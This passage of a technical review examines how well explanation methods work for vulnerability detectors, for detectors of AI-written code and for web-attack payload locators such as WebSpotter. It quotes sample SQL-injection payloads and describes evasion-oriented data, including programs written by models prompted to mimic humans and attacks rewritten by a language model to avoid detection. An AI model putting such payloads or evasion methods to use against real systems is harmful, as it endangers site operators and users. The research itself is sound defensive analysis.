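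Gu and colleagues compared WAVES with a version of LineVul that had no pre-training, because they suspected that information about BigVul's test functions had leaked into the pre-trained model. Pre-training had greatly improved LineVul on BigVul but made no significant difference on two other datasets. They also excluded functions whose vulnerable statements lay beyond the 512-token limit. The table gives the share of vulnerable functions with a vulnerable statement ranked first, in the top three and in the top five. CVEfixes is a second dataset taken from repairs.

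| Dataset | Detector | First place | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | LineVul without pre-training | 0.005 | 0.252 | 0.375 |
| BigVul | WAVES | 0.283 | 0.484 | 0.609 |
| CVEfixes | LineVul without pre-training | 0.221 | 0.469 | 0.585 |
| CVEfixes | WAVES | 0.322 | 0.556 | 0.650 |

LineVul's 0.005 on BigVul means that its top-ranked statement was vulnerable in about three of 626 functions. Random choice would do much better. The functions in this test have about 20 statements on average, and the vulnerable ones have about three vulnerable statements each, which would give a success rate of roughly 15%. Attention must therefore have fallen consistently on a statement that repairs rarely change, perhaps the opening line of the function. (The opening line was also among the most relevant in Pintore and colleagues' `strcpy` example.)

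WAVES is clearly better than this version of LineVul, but Gu and colleagues give no random baseline either. If a function has 20 statements and three are vulnerable, a random order puts at least one of them in the top five about 60% of the time, so WAVES's 0.609 would be about what chance gives. If only one statement is vulnerable, the chance is 25%, and 0.609 would be a good result. When WAVES itself selects which BigVul statements to flag, its precision is 0.183, so more than four out of five flagged statements are not annotated as vulnerable.

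An advantage of this design is that it needs no separate attribution method, because the flagged statement determines the label in the last step. But the transformer has already mixed information from the whole function into each statement's vector, so a high score may come from something on another line. The training also rewards whichever statement best predicts the function's label. If a shortcut predicts the label better than the flaw does, WAVES will learn to flag the shortcut.

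Pintore and colleagues propose adding Detection Alignment to the training objective, so that a detector learns to concentrate on the annotated lines. Mistakes in the annotations would then matter even more than they do in testing, because the detector would learn them. Training could also raise Detection Alignment by changing the attribution without changing what the detector relies on, and a test with repaired functions would be needed to detect this.

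Attention is still used to locate vulnerable code. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) developed LOVA, which does this with the self-attention of large language models, because these models have trouble staying accurate over long stretches of code.

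## Explaining detectors of AI-written code

A student whose program a detector labels "AI-generated" will want to know why, but an explanation of that label is harder to check than an explanation of a vulnerability, which researchers can compare with the lines that a programmer repaired. Authorship usually can't be located in particular lines. If a language model wrote the whole program, every line is equally machine-written, so annotators can't mark the lines that an explanation should highlight.

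### The Droid detectors

In *Droid* (2025), Orel, Paul and colleagues collected more than a million programs in seven programming languages and trained classifiers to sort them by author. The human programs (47%) come from GitHub, programming competitions and code published with research papers. To produce the AI-generated programs (25%), the researchers gave 43 language models docstrings, competition problems or instructions that another model had derived from human code. For the "refined" programs (13%), a model continued human code, filled a gap in it or rewrote it. The "adversarial" programs (15%) come from models that the researchers prompted or trained to write like people.

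The DroidDetect detectors are ModernBERT models in two sizes. ModernBERT is a transformer pre-trained on text and code. The larger detector reached an F1 score of 0.99 at distinguishing human-written from machine-generated code, and 0.94 at sorting code into four classes.

A version trained only on general-purpose code scored 0.99 on such code but 0.54 on competition programs, so some of what it had learned was specific to general-purpose code. The full detectors correctly classified 99% of the programs in an outside collection of Python code rewritten by a Llama model, and 94% to 96% of those in an outside collection of human code.

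### Comments, blank lines and punctuation

Orel and colleagues used gradient attribution and attention maps to look for patterns behind the predictions. Much of the attention was on punctuation, such as colons, semicolons and arrows. They point out that earlier research found the same tendency in BERT models generally, so it may have little to do with authorship. The gradients highlighted long, descriptive comments and detailed explanations, which they consider typical of language models. Consecutive blank lines and extra spaces also seemed to influence the label.

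They warn that these results are "somewhat noisy and may not always be fully faithful". They give no figures for how often each pattern occurred and don't specify which gradient method they used. The method may matter, because ModernBERT is similar to BERT, where the choice of gradient method determined whether planted shortcuts ranked at the top.

In one of Orel and colleagues' examples, DroidDetect labeled a short human-written Python program as AI-generated. The program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both the gradients and the attention maps highlighted the comment `# Your code here`. The researchers suggest that this comment resembles "Here is your code", a common phrase in chatbot replies.

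This explanation is plausible, but so are others. The comment looks like part of an exercise template for students to fill in, and language models may write similar placeholders when they produce unfinished code. The tidy description of the function's return value could also have contributed to the label. A human reader would probably notice the misspelled variable `already_occured` and a line of commented-out code, which both suggest that a person wrote the code. Deleting the placeholder and running the detector again would show whether the label depended on it, but Orel and colleagues don't report trying this.

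Another example shows how easily people can find a reason for a highlight after seeing it. DroidDetect also mislabeled a human-written Java competition program as AI-written, and the gradients highlighted a comment containing the words "basically say". Orel and colleagues describe such wording as common when language models explain code. But the comment is a hasty note that starts with "just spam", and the same highlight would have seemed an even better explanation if the label had been "human-written".

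DroidDetect also made the opposite mistake, labeling a machine-written C++ file as human, and here the explanation is more plausible. Both methods highlighted a comment about the software licence. Licence notices are common in public repositories, so the classifier could well be treating them as a sign of human authorship. Removing the notice would be an easy way to test this too.

### Agreement with hand-built features

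Orel and colleagues also trained CatBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, on 733 measurements of each program, such as average line length, the proportion of whitespace and the number of empty lines. The length of variable names and the density of comments consistently ranked among the strongest features by SHAP value, but the rest of the ranking changed with the number of classes. The researchers note that DroidDetect's sensitivity to blank lines and spaces matches the behaviour of the CatBoost features.

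This agreement is good evidence about the data. If comment density helps CatBoost, then human and machine programs in the collection differ in comment density. DroidDetect could have learned to use that difference, but it may not have. The average F1 score across languages is 0.90 for CatBoost and 0.99 for the basic version of DroidDetect, so DroidDetect must be using something that CatBoost missed. We can't tell what it is from the agreement on comments and blank lines.

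Agreement is also less surprising when everyone expects the same features to matter. *AICD Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors of AI-written code, includes a prompt for identifying a program's author with a language model. The prompt lists signs to look for, including dense, uniform comments, descriptive names and "spotless spacing". An analyst with this list in mind would find a highlighted comment convincing whether or not the detector had used it.

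In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) used feature importance to explain another classifier, a random forest trained on simple measurements of code. It reached an F1 score of 0.971. Average indentation with spaces, indentation with tabs and the share of blank lines were among the most important features, so the researchers conclude that whitespace strongly separates human from machine code. The ranking reflects how much each feature helped the decision trees sort programs in this dataset, so it doesn't show how well the forest would do on reformatted code.

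Whitespace can also separate two classes for reasons unrelated to style. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes datasets of scientific abstracts in which every human text contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine texts. The human abstracts still had the line breaks of their source files, while a model had written the machine ones as a single block. Checking for a double space classified one of these datasets with 99% accuracy. Nobody has shown that the extra spaces in Droid have a similar origin, but a highlight on a space would look the same either way.

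### Erasing the formatting

A more direct way to find out whether a detector needs formatting is to remove the formatting. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, did this with a detector of their own. They trained two small add-ons to a language model for code, one on machine-written files and one on human files. Each token's score is

s_t = log p_AI(token | earlier tokens) − log p_human(token | earlier tokens)

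and the file's score is the average over all tokens. No separate attribution method is necessary, because the token scores add up to the file's score by construction. They still don't show why a token has its score, since that depends on everything before it.

Xu and colleagues edited their test files at two levels. The mild edit removed spaces at the ends of lines and reduced each run of blank lines to one. The full edit also removed all indentation and blank lines, and reduced every run of spaces to one. Neither edit changed any visible character. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a file with some AI involvement scores higher than a human-written one, where 0.5 is chance. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on whitespace measurements alone.

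| What the AI did | Original files | Mild edit | Full edit | Whitespace classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the file from a specification | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.925 | 0.650 |
| Same, with models absent from training | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.941 | 0.643 |
| Rewrote a human file | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.914 | 0.666 |
| Completed a human file | 0.711 | 0.699 | 0.675 | 0.539 |
| Refactored a human file | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.741 | 0.600 |
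| Filled gaps in a human file | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.504 |
| Average | 0.838 | 0.828 | 0.802 | 0.600 |

The detector lost only 0.035 on average, so most of its performance doesn't depend on formatting. Editing the files gives much stronger evidence than a heatmap. A heatmap divides one score among the tokens of one file, and the division depends on the attribution method. The editing test removes the suspected cause from every file and measures the detector's own output. It also works for properties that no single token has, such as the proportion of blank lines.

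Removing formatting hardly changed the detector's performance, even though Python code without indentation doesn't run, so the usual objection to deletion tests, that they create unfamiliar input, matters little here. But the small drop doesn't prove that the detector ignored formatting in the original files, since it may have relied on other features once the formatting was gone, as with the toy detector's two tokens.

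### Stripping the comments

Leaving out comments lowered the average AUROC of Xu and colleagues' detector from 0.837 to 0.802, about as much as erasing the formatting did. But the share of AI-involved files that it caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human files fell from 47.1% to 21.4%. Comments therefore matter a great deal when false accusations must be rare, as a university would probably want. Xu and colleagues report only AUROC for the formatting test, so erasing the formatting may have caused a similar drop in the share of files caught.

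They appear to have left the comments' scores out of the average without deleting the comments from the files. If so, the score of a line of code could still reflect the comment above it, and deleting the comments might have a larger effect.

*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) removed comments and docstrings from the programs. Its detector estimates the task a program was meant to solve and takes it into account when scoring the code. On a set of short Python problems without comments, the best version averaged 94.2 out of 100, compared with 71.0 for a method that uses only the probability of the code. Machine-written code can therefore be detected without comments, but a different detector, such as DroidDetect, could still depend on them.

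*Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, 2024) combines feature importance with an edit test, so that one can be checked against the other. The researchers trained eight CatBoost classifiers, one for each combination of four language models and two kinds of code (single functions and whole classes). SHAP ranked the ratio of comments to code as the most important feature overall and among the top three for seven of the eight classifiers. The researchers then removed the comment features from the machine-written samples.

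After the edit, seven of the eight classifiers did as well as before or better. The AUROC of the eighth, for classes written by the model GPT-OSS, fell from 0.808 to 0.490, which is no better than guessing. Comment features had accounted for only 23.0% of that classifier's total SHAP importance, compared with 64.5% for the classifier of GPT-3.5's functions, which the edit didn't harm.

Rahman and colleagues write that GPT-3.5's functions stand out for their brevity and lack of comments, which probably explains this result. If the classifier recognises code by its lack of comments, removing comments can't disguise it, but adding some might. Comments may have mattered, as SHAP indicated, but their high importance score didn't predict the effect of removing them. An edit test should move the suspected feature towards the other class, and a researcher who tries only one direction may wrongly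 rule out a feature that the classifier relies on.

Xu and colleagues also trained a version of DroidDetect on their own data, but they edited the input only for their own detector. Their results still suggest caution about Droid. The best of the detectors they had trained on other data reached an AUROC of 0.725 on Droid's programs, while one of these detectors reached 0.996 after training on Droid itself. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the difference between the classes is specific to how each collection was made. A highlighted comment could therefore reflect a collection's prompts or filters more than any lasting habit of language models.

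### Files with two authors

When a person and a model each write part of a file, researchers can check highlighted lines against a record of who wrote them. Xu and colleagues trained an additional network to score each line. Its line-level AUROC was 0.927 when a model had written the end of a human file, but only 0.599 after refactoring, where the typical machine-written stretch was two lines long.

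They also ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, which they counted as human-written. The line scorer wrongly flagged 17.3% of lines, but when it averaged its scores over each file, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of files. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the thresholds differ, but Xu and colleagues warn that showing reviewers such highlights without separate calibration would make unreliable evidence look like proof.

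### Explaining tokens in groups

Even a faithful token score can be hard to interpret. If an explanation highlights `<`, the model may be treating it as a comparison, as part of a data type or as the start of the PHP tag `<?`. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) try to resolve this ambiguity by showing which other tokens the model represents similarly.

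Sharma and colleagues ran 30,000 programs through CodeBERT and two other models and collected the vector for each token at each layer. They then used the K-means algorithm to sort the vectors into 350 groups, and a language model to describe what the members of each group had in common. One group contained mathematical functions such as `abs`, `floor` and `pow`. To explain a prediction, they use integrated gradients to select the top tokens that together account for half of the total attribution. A small classifier assigns each selected token to a group, and the analyst sees the group alongside the token. If `<` is in a group with `>` and `==`, the model presumably represents it as a comparison.

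They tested whether the groups stay the same when a program is edited without changing its behaviour. Their measure is 1 minus the average overlap between the groups before and after the edit, so a lower score means the groups changed less. The average score was 0.288. Renaming variables scored about 0.33, and structural changes scored up to 0.47, with reordering statements the most disruptive of these.

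Three researchers then judged explanations from a version of CodeBERT that identifies the programming language of code. The highlighted token alone was a satisfactory explanation in 24.3% of cases. In another 37.0%, the token was insufficient but the group helped. In the remaining cases, nearly 39%, neither was enough. The judges agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.577 for the first question and 0.525 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement.

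The study measures plausibility. The judges knew the prediction and saw a language model's opinion on whether the group helped to explain it, which may have influenced them. A comparison with randomly chosen groups would have been useful. If integrated gradients select the wrong token, a clear description of its group only makes the wrong explanation easier to understand. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the weaknesses of attribution, and they found attributions unstable on the harder task of detecting compilation errors.

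They didn't test authorship, and their method would need changes to handle it. They discard the most frequent tokens, such as `{` and `;`, to keep them from dominating the groups. They also split programs with a parser, which normally ignores blank lines and spacing. The method would therefore miss much of the punctuation and whitespace that stood out in DroidDetect. Judges would also have a harder task, because nobody knows for certain which tokens indicate a language model, whereas a programmer can recognize `<?` as PHP.

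## Finding the malicious field in a web request

An attack on a website usually has a definite location, whereas nobody can mark the lines that make a program machine-written. The attacker hides the harmful text, or payload, in one or a few fields of an HTTP request, and the other fields look like those in an ordinary request. Annotators can therefore mark the fields that contain the payload, and researchers can score an explanation against those marks. Li, Mei and colleagues (2026) evaluated WebSpotter this way in *Achieving Interpretable DL-based Web Attack Detection through Malicious Payload Localization*. WebSpotter takes a request flagged by an existing detector and identifies the fields that contain the payload.

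### A request as a list of fields

The main example is a request to the member page of a Spanish web shop. Its body has 13 parameters, including a name, an address and a postcode. The value of `password` decodes to `encUmb2ad3'; DROP TABLE usuarios`. As in the toy request, the quote closes a string in the database query. The semicolon then ends the query, and the rest is a command to delete the database's table of users. WebSpotter should therefore identify `password` as the malicious field.

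WebSpotter splits a request into units according to the HTTP standard: the method (such as GET or POST), each segment of the URL's path, each query parameter, each header and each key-value pair in the body. The example request has at least 26 units. WebSpotter flattens JSON bodies into key-value pairs first. It ignores bodies in other formats, which could be encrypted, so it can't find a payload in them.

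An attack can also need several fields at once. One exploit against the web application Jorani uses the `language` parameter to reach a forbidden directory and the `login` parameter to inject PHP code. WebSpotter therefore classifies each unit separately as malicious or not.

### From gradients to a field

The detector in most of the experiments is TextCNN, a small convolutional network with 1.37 million parameters. Once it has flagged a request, WebSpotter works through four steps:

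1. It moves in 50 equal steps from an empty request, whose embeddings are all zero, to the real one. At each step it computes the gradient of the score for the predicted label, and then it averages the gradients: Gᵢⱼ = (1/50) × Σₖ ∂F(k/50 × e)/∂eᵢⱼ, where eᵢⱼ is component j of the embedding of token i.
2. It multiplies each token's average gradient by the token's embedding and adds up the components: Sᵢ = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ × eᵢⱼ.
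3. It adds up the token scores in each field.
4. It passes the field's score, along with other information, to a random forest, which decides whether the field is malicious.

The first two steps amount to integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros.

WebSpotter finds out which tokens belong to which field by removing one field at a time, running the detector's preprocessing on the shortened request and checking which tokens have disappeared. This works even if the preprocessing handles the request as a whole.

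Li and colleagues sum the token scores in each field because the scores in harmless fields are roughly normally distributed around zero and should cancel, while the high scores in a payload add up. The sum for a harmless field does average zero, but its spread grows with the field's length. If the scores are independent, the sum over 100 harmless tokens is typically ten times as far from zero as a single score. Long harmless fields are therefore more likely to look suspicious than short ones.

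The random forest receives 266 numbers for each field. The first ten are the field's own score and the nine highest scores among the other fields. Suppose the password scores 14, the email address 2 and everything else about 0. The forest receives 14, 2, 0 and so on for the password, and 2, 14, 0 and so on for the email address, so it can learn that a score of 2 means little when another field in the same request scores 14.

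The other 256 numbers come from Nomic-embed, a language model that converts the field's text into a vector independently of the detector.

The forest learns from attacks in which someone has marked the payloads. Li and colleagues mostly used 1% of the attacks in the training data, or 117 requests for the web shop. They randomly discarded harmless examples until both classes were the same size, because most fields are harmless.

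### Accuracy on three datasets

The example request comes from CSIC, a dataset of traffic to one web shop. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) describes CSIC's normal traffic as synthetic. The dataset did not label payload locations, so two doctoral students added the labels. PKDD, a dataset from a 2007 data-mining challenge, already had them, but its creators had replaced some harmless fields with random strings.

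Li and colleagues built the third dataset, FPAD, by combining CSIC's harmless requests with new attacks. They collected more than 1,580 payloads from scanners and open-source projects, including exploits of the 2021 Log4j vulnerability, and inserted them into requests. FPAD also has an out-of-distribution set of 21,306 attacks with different, more complex payloads, such as SQL injections for Oracle databases.

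The table gives the F1 score for identifying malicious fields, calculated for each attack and then averaged. The text-only locator uses the same forest and text vectors as WebSpotter but none of the detector's scores. *Locate-Then-Detect* is an earlier supervised locator.

| Locator | Attacks annotated | CSIC | PKDD | FPAD | FPAD, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSpotter | 1% | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.970 |
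| WebSpotter | All | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.988 |
| Text only | 1% | 0.499 | 0.171 | 0.828 | 0.834 |
| Text only | All | 0.900 | 0.589 | 0.991 | 0.986 |
| *Locate-Then-Detect* | 1% | 0.361 | 0.507 | 0.581 | 0.606 |
| *Locate-Then-Detect* | All | 0.520 | 0.826 | 0.837 | 0.845 |

Using the detector's scores greatly reduces the amount of annotation needed. On CSIC, WebSpotter does better with 117 annotated attacks than the text-only locator does with the full annotated set. Annotation is slow. Two security experts needed more than 16 working hours to mark the payloads in five days of attacks on one real application.

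The 0.970 on unfamiliar payloads is a better guide to performance on new attacks than the 0.988 on FPAD's ordinary test set, where the attacks use the same payloads as the training data and differ only in their harmless fields. Even in the test with unfamiliar payloads, though, the harmless fields come from the same shop.

*Locate-Then-Detect* (2019) searches a long request in two stages. One network proposes suspicious regions, and a second decides whether those regions are malicious. The reported location is therefore more closely tied to the decision than an explanation added afterwards would be. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the method's mistakes often came from using fixed-length stretches of text as candidates. In one request, it marked both the malicious `B1` parameter and the harmless `ntc` parameter just before it.

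### Replacing the parts of WebSpotter

Li and colleagues replaced or removed one part of WebSpotter at a time, again with 1% of the attacks annotated. These are the F1 scores:

| Version | CSIC | PKDD | FPAD | FPAD, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full WebSpotter | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.970 |
| SHAP for token scores | 0.537 | 0.964 | 0.942 | 0.923 |
| LEMNA for token scores | 0.855 | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.949 |
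| Padding out one token at a time | 0.907 | 0.982 | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Plain gradients | 0.903 | 0.930 | 0.971 | 0.963 |
| Forest without text vectors | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.944 | 0.917 |
| Threshold on field scores, no forest | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.947 | 0.921 |

The last version flags every field whose score is more than one standard deviation above the request's average. It needs no annotated attacks, and it still finds the right fields most of the time. By contrast, the vulnerability detectors' highlights matched the repaired lines hardly better than chance. A field is easier to find than a line of code, and the harmless parts of an attack request can be almost identical to a normal request. In FPAD, Li and colleagues inserted the payloads themselves, so the detector had little besides the payload to distinguish an attack from a normal request.

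Text vectors improve the forest's F1 score by only 0.002 on CSIC, but by 0.044 on FPAD and 0.053 on its out-of-distribution set. Without them, the forest does slightly worse than the simple threshold on both FPAD sets.

SHAP scored 0.537 on CSIC, barely above the text-only locator's 0.499, so its token scores added almost nothing. This may be because Li and colleagues gave SHAP only 500 altered copies of each request. On long texts, LIME needed about 1,000 to find planted words reliably. But SHAP scored 0.964 on PKDD with the same number of copies. Li and colleagues suggest that the random strings in PKDD's harmless fields made the task easier.

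Multiplying the average gradient by the embedding also mattered. Summing the gradients without this step lowered the score on CSIC from 0.972 to 0.804.

### A better answer for the operator

Li and colleagues added the text vectors because a detector's shortcuts could otherwise mislead the locator. For instance, if all the attacks in the training data target one page, the detector may associate that page's path with attacks. The path then gets a high score, and a simple threshold would flag it. The forest can classify the path's text as ordinary and leave it out.

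In a real example from the web shop, the `login` parameter contains the SQL injection `" AND "1"="1`, and the `email` parameter contains the harmless address `gopi_belcher@bahiadelasirenas.mq`. The threshold version flags both parameters, while the full version flags only `login`. Li and colleagues think the detector gave weight to the address because it was unfamiliar and contained special characters.

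The second answer is more useful to an operator who wants to block the attack. But the engineers who maintain the detector would want to know about the email address, because customers with unusual addresses might trigger false alarms. WebSpotter's final output doesn't show them this, because the forest is a second classifier that judges the request itself and learns from annotations of where the payload is, not of what the detector used.

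A locator can get a high F1 score without showing how the detector works. With all the attacks annotated, the text-only locator reaches 0.991 on FPAD, but it never runs the detector, so it would pick the same fields even if the detector relied on the time of day.

Li and colleagues claim that gradients reflect each feature's contribution "more faithfully" than methods that use altered copies or surrogate models, because gradients use the network's internals directly. Their experiments measure localisation, which is a form of plausibility, so they don't test this claim. Integrated gradients could score higher because they are more faithful or because they happen to match the annotations better.

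Their explanation for the other methods' poor results on CSIC makes this problem worse. They say that detectors tend to overfit on this simple dataset, which biases the other methods' explanations. But if a detector has learned peculiarities of the dataset, a faithful explanation ought to highlight them, which should lower its localisation score. SHAP's score of 0.537 may well be due to noise, but an F1 score can't distinguish a noisy explanation from an accurate explanation of a bad detector.

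A deletion test would have taken little extra work. WebSpotter already removes each field in turn to match tokens to fields, so the researchers needed only to run the detector on the shortened requests as well. Deletion also does less damage here than in source code, since a request usually remains valid HTTP without one of its parameters. The shortened request could still be unfamiliar to the detector if the shop's forms always send the same parameters. Replacing the suspicious email address with a common one would avoid this problem and show directly whether the address had raised the score.

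### The right field for the wrong reason

A detector may be using something other than the attack even when its own scores point to the right field. Kisielewicz and colleagues found an example in a public benchmark for web firewalls. Every attack in the benchmark has its payload in a parameter called `p`. They trained a classifier on the method, content type, host, path and parameter names, without parameter values, and it separated attacks from normal traffic with an AUROC of 1.000. An attribution for this classifier could easily highlight `p`, and an annotator would mark that as correct, although the classifier had never seen a payload. When they moved the payloads into the parameters of real requests, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.496.

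A classifier can also rely on a shortcut inside the payload. The benchmark's software writes characters such as parentheses as percent codes, which browsers rarely do. A classifier that counted short character sequences caught 88% of cross-site scripting attacks (attempts to run a script in another user's browser), although it had never trained on that type. After Kisielewicz and colleagues decoded the values and retrained the classifier, it caught only 15%. It had apparently relied on the encoding. Even a perfect field-level explanation would not have revealed this, because the encoding was in the same field as the attack.

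PKDD has a similar weakness. In four of the six attack types that Kisielewicz and colleagues tested, 70% to 99% of the attacks contain a run of at least three encoded spaces, compared with 0.1% of harmless requests. If these runs are in the annotated fields, WebSpotter could get a nearly perfect score on PKDD even with a detector that only looked for spaces.

### Recent exploits and live applications

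Li and colleagues collected more than 750 exploits of vulnerabilities in the public CVE database to test WebSpotter on attacks that had not been built for a benchmark. They added the 2021 exploits to FPAD's training data and tested on those from 2022 to 2024. WebSpotter's F1 score was 0.868 with 1% of the training attacks annotated and 0.891 with all of them. The text-only locator scored 0.544 and 0.550, so further annotation hardly helped it. The exploits target many different programs, whose harmless fields are very different from a Spanish shop's, and a text-only locator tends to flag those fields as malicious.

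This result suggests that the detector's scores matter most on unfamiliar traffic. It is also a more realistic estimate of WebSpotter's accuracy than the benchmark figures, since the F1 score falls by about a tenth when the surrounding requests change.

The next test used two e-government applications, G1 and G2, hosted by a large Chinese internet provider. With the first day's attacks added to the training data, WebSpotter located the payloads in later attacks with F1 scores of 0.945 on G1 and 0.928 on G2. The detector's F1 score on G1 was lower, at 0.872, partly because it confused unfamiliar attack types. WebSpotter can therefore identify the right field even when the detector mislabels the type of attack.

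But the G1 and G2 datasets contain only attacks, and the harmless requests in FPAD all come from the CSIC shop. In training, any sign that a request was meant for a government application, such as its path, would therefore have predicted an attack. Li and colleagues don't report what the simple threshold version flags on G1 and G2. If it often flagged paths or ordinary parameters, that would be evidence that the detector had learned this shortcut and the forest was correcting for it.

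### Turning locations into firewall rules

Many websites use a web application firewall, which blocks requests that match written rules. Li and colleagues used WebSpotter's output to draft new rules for attacks that the detector catches and the firewall misses. Their software groups the flagged fields by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. It then drafts a rule for each group that matches the characters all its fields share, in the same order, with any text between them.

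For example, one group contains `admin") or "1"="1"` and `admin") or "user"="user"/*`, both in the parameter `id`. The resulting rule blocks any `id` that contains `admin") or "`, `"="` and a closing `"`, in that order, with anything in between. Without the location, the software would have to compare entire requests and couldn't restrict the rule to `id`.

They tested the rules on Coraza, an open-source firewall with a widely used standard rule set:

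| Dataset | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPAD | 0.742 | 0.934 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| CVE exploits | 0.840 | 0.947 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| G1 | 0.358 | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| G2 | 0.744 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The gain on G1 is very large, but these figures probably make the rules look better than they are. Li and colleagues don't describe a separate set of attacks for the second measurement, so the firewall may have been tested on the same requests the software used to draft the rules. The harmless requests in all four tests came from FPAD, and therefore from the web shop, so a rule that blocked half of the government applications' legitimate visitors would not have lowered the precision for G1 or G2.

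The rules are intended as drafts for an operator to check, which is sensible because a wrong location can produce a rule that blocks harmless text. Drafting rules also suits WebSpotter's design, because a rule has to match the attack and the operator therefore has little reason to care whether the detector responded to the payload or to something next to it.

### Locating payloads with attention

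Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WADBERT*, locate malicious parameters without any annotations of payloads. Their detector encodes the URL path with one transformer and each parameter separately with another. An attention layer then lets the n parameters exchange information, and the detector averages the results. The score of parameter k is the average attention it receives over all H attention heads and all n parameters:

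sₖ = (1/(H × n)) × Σₕ Σₗ A⁽ʰ⁾ₗₖ

WADBERT gives each of the n parameters in a request a score. The scores add up to 1, and WADBERT flags every parameter that scores at least 1/n. In one request with five parameters, the parameter containing a script scored 0.799 and the others about 0.05 each.

This attention is easier to interpret than the attention in most transformers. Jain and Wallace suspected that mixing words before the attention layer was one reason attention weights disagreed with other measures of importance. In WADBERT, each parameter's vector represents only that parameter when it reaches the attention layer. Because the detector averages the layer's results, a parameter's weight in each head is its exact share of that head's average.

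But a large share may not mean a large effect on the label. The classifier might ignore that parameter's vector or treat it as a sign of harmless traffic. The URL also reaches the classifier by a separate route. Luo and colleagues describe the scores as cues for an analyst, not causal explanations.

WADBERT, by Luo and colleagues, located malicious parameters with an F1 score of 0.986 on 1,576 attacks matched to WebSpotter's CSIC test set. WebSpotter reached 0.982 on the full set with all the training attacks annotated. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Luo and colleagues used fewer than half of the attacks and scored only parameters, whereas WebSpotter must also consider path segments. WADBERT's threshold also has a weakness. It is 1/n, which is the average score, so at least one parameter always reaches it. If the payload is in the URL path, WADBERT will therefore flag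 a harmless parameter.

### Asking a language model

Li and colleagues also gave three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-72B and LLaMA3-70B) ten solved examples and lists of fields, and asked which fields were malicious. GPT-4o-mini came close to WebSpotter on FPAD, but all three did much worse on CSIC and PKDD. They did especially badly on attacks that inject nothing, such as requests for pages a visitor isn't supposed to reach. Li and colleagues think the models lacked information about what normal requests to the application look like.

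Newer models have since replaced all three, and the newer tests measure detection instead of localisation. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested Jev and Clef, two models released in September and October 2026 that return a probability for a yes-or-no question. Without any training on the task, both flagged at least 97.6% of each of seven attack types for closer inspection, with flags on harmless requests limited to 5%, but neither identifies the malicious field. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o-mini at locating payloads, but it would still need information about the application to recognise a forbidden page.

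*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao et al., 2026) compared how well four language models explain attack payloads with how well they detect them. The models were generally good at naming the type of attack and describing its purpose, but poor at judging its severity. Failure to understand the payload accounted for only 12.5% to 50% of missed attacks. Because a model can describe an attack correctly and still not flag it, a good description is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict.

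### Explanations checked by deletion

Some studies of related detectors did run a deletion test. Adilzhanova, Amirkanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeBERT to classify payloads as harmless, ordinary attacks or attacks that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to avoid detection. They explained its labels with attention and SHAP, then deleted the highlighted tokens. They report that both methods found tokens relevant to the decision, and that the detector used different strategies for ordinary and rewritten attacks. That difference could reflect patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini's rewriting, since it rewrote all the attacks in that class. Testing the detector on another model's rewrites would help check this.

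*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) applies the test to explanations that a language model writes itself. The traffic consists of commands to industrial equipment, not web requests. The model labels each message and cites tokens as evidence. Every cited token occurred in the message, but this only rules out invented quotations. Removing one cited token lowered the model's score by 0.084 on average, removing two lowered it by 0.148, and removing three by 0.200.

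The study also changed one cited token at a time to a value more typical of the opposite class, such as replacing function code 129 with 3. This reversed the label in 23.43% of cases. In the rest, the label stayed the same without the original token, so that token was not necessary for the decision, even if it contributed to the score.

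## Highlighting unexpected tokens in web requests

WebSpotter depends on the labeled attacks that Li and colleagues had, some with marked payloads. Many websites have no such collection, but they all have ordinary traffic, and some detectors learn from that alone. These detectors score each request by how much it differs from normal traffic and label it an attack if the score is above a threshold. Since they never learn what an attack looks like, an explanation has to show what was unusual about the request. The need for such explanations predates transformers. In *Visualization and Explanation of Payload-Based Anomaly Detection*, Rieck and Laskov (2009) argued that an intrusion detector must help people assess an incident as well as raise the alarm.

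### Removing one token at a time

In *HTTP2vec*, Gniewkowski, Maciejewski and colleagues (2021) built a detector that needs labeled attacks only for its last step. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on normal requests by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the network predict them. The trained network turns each request into a vector of 3,072 numbers. A simple classifier then learns from labeled examples to separate the vectors of normal requests from those of attacks.

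To explain a label, the method removes one token at a time, recomputes the vector and measures its distance from the boundary. If the shortened request is closer to the boundary, the token counted towards "attack". The distances within each request are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each is compared with their average. Unless all the distances are equal, this comparison will always mark some token as suspicious, even in a harmless request.

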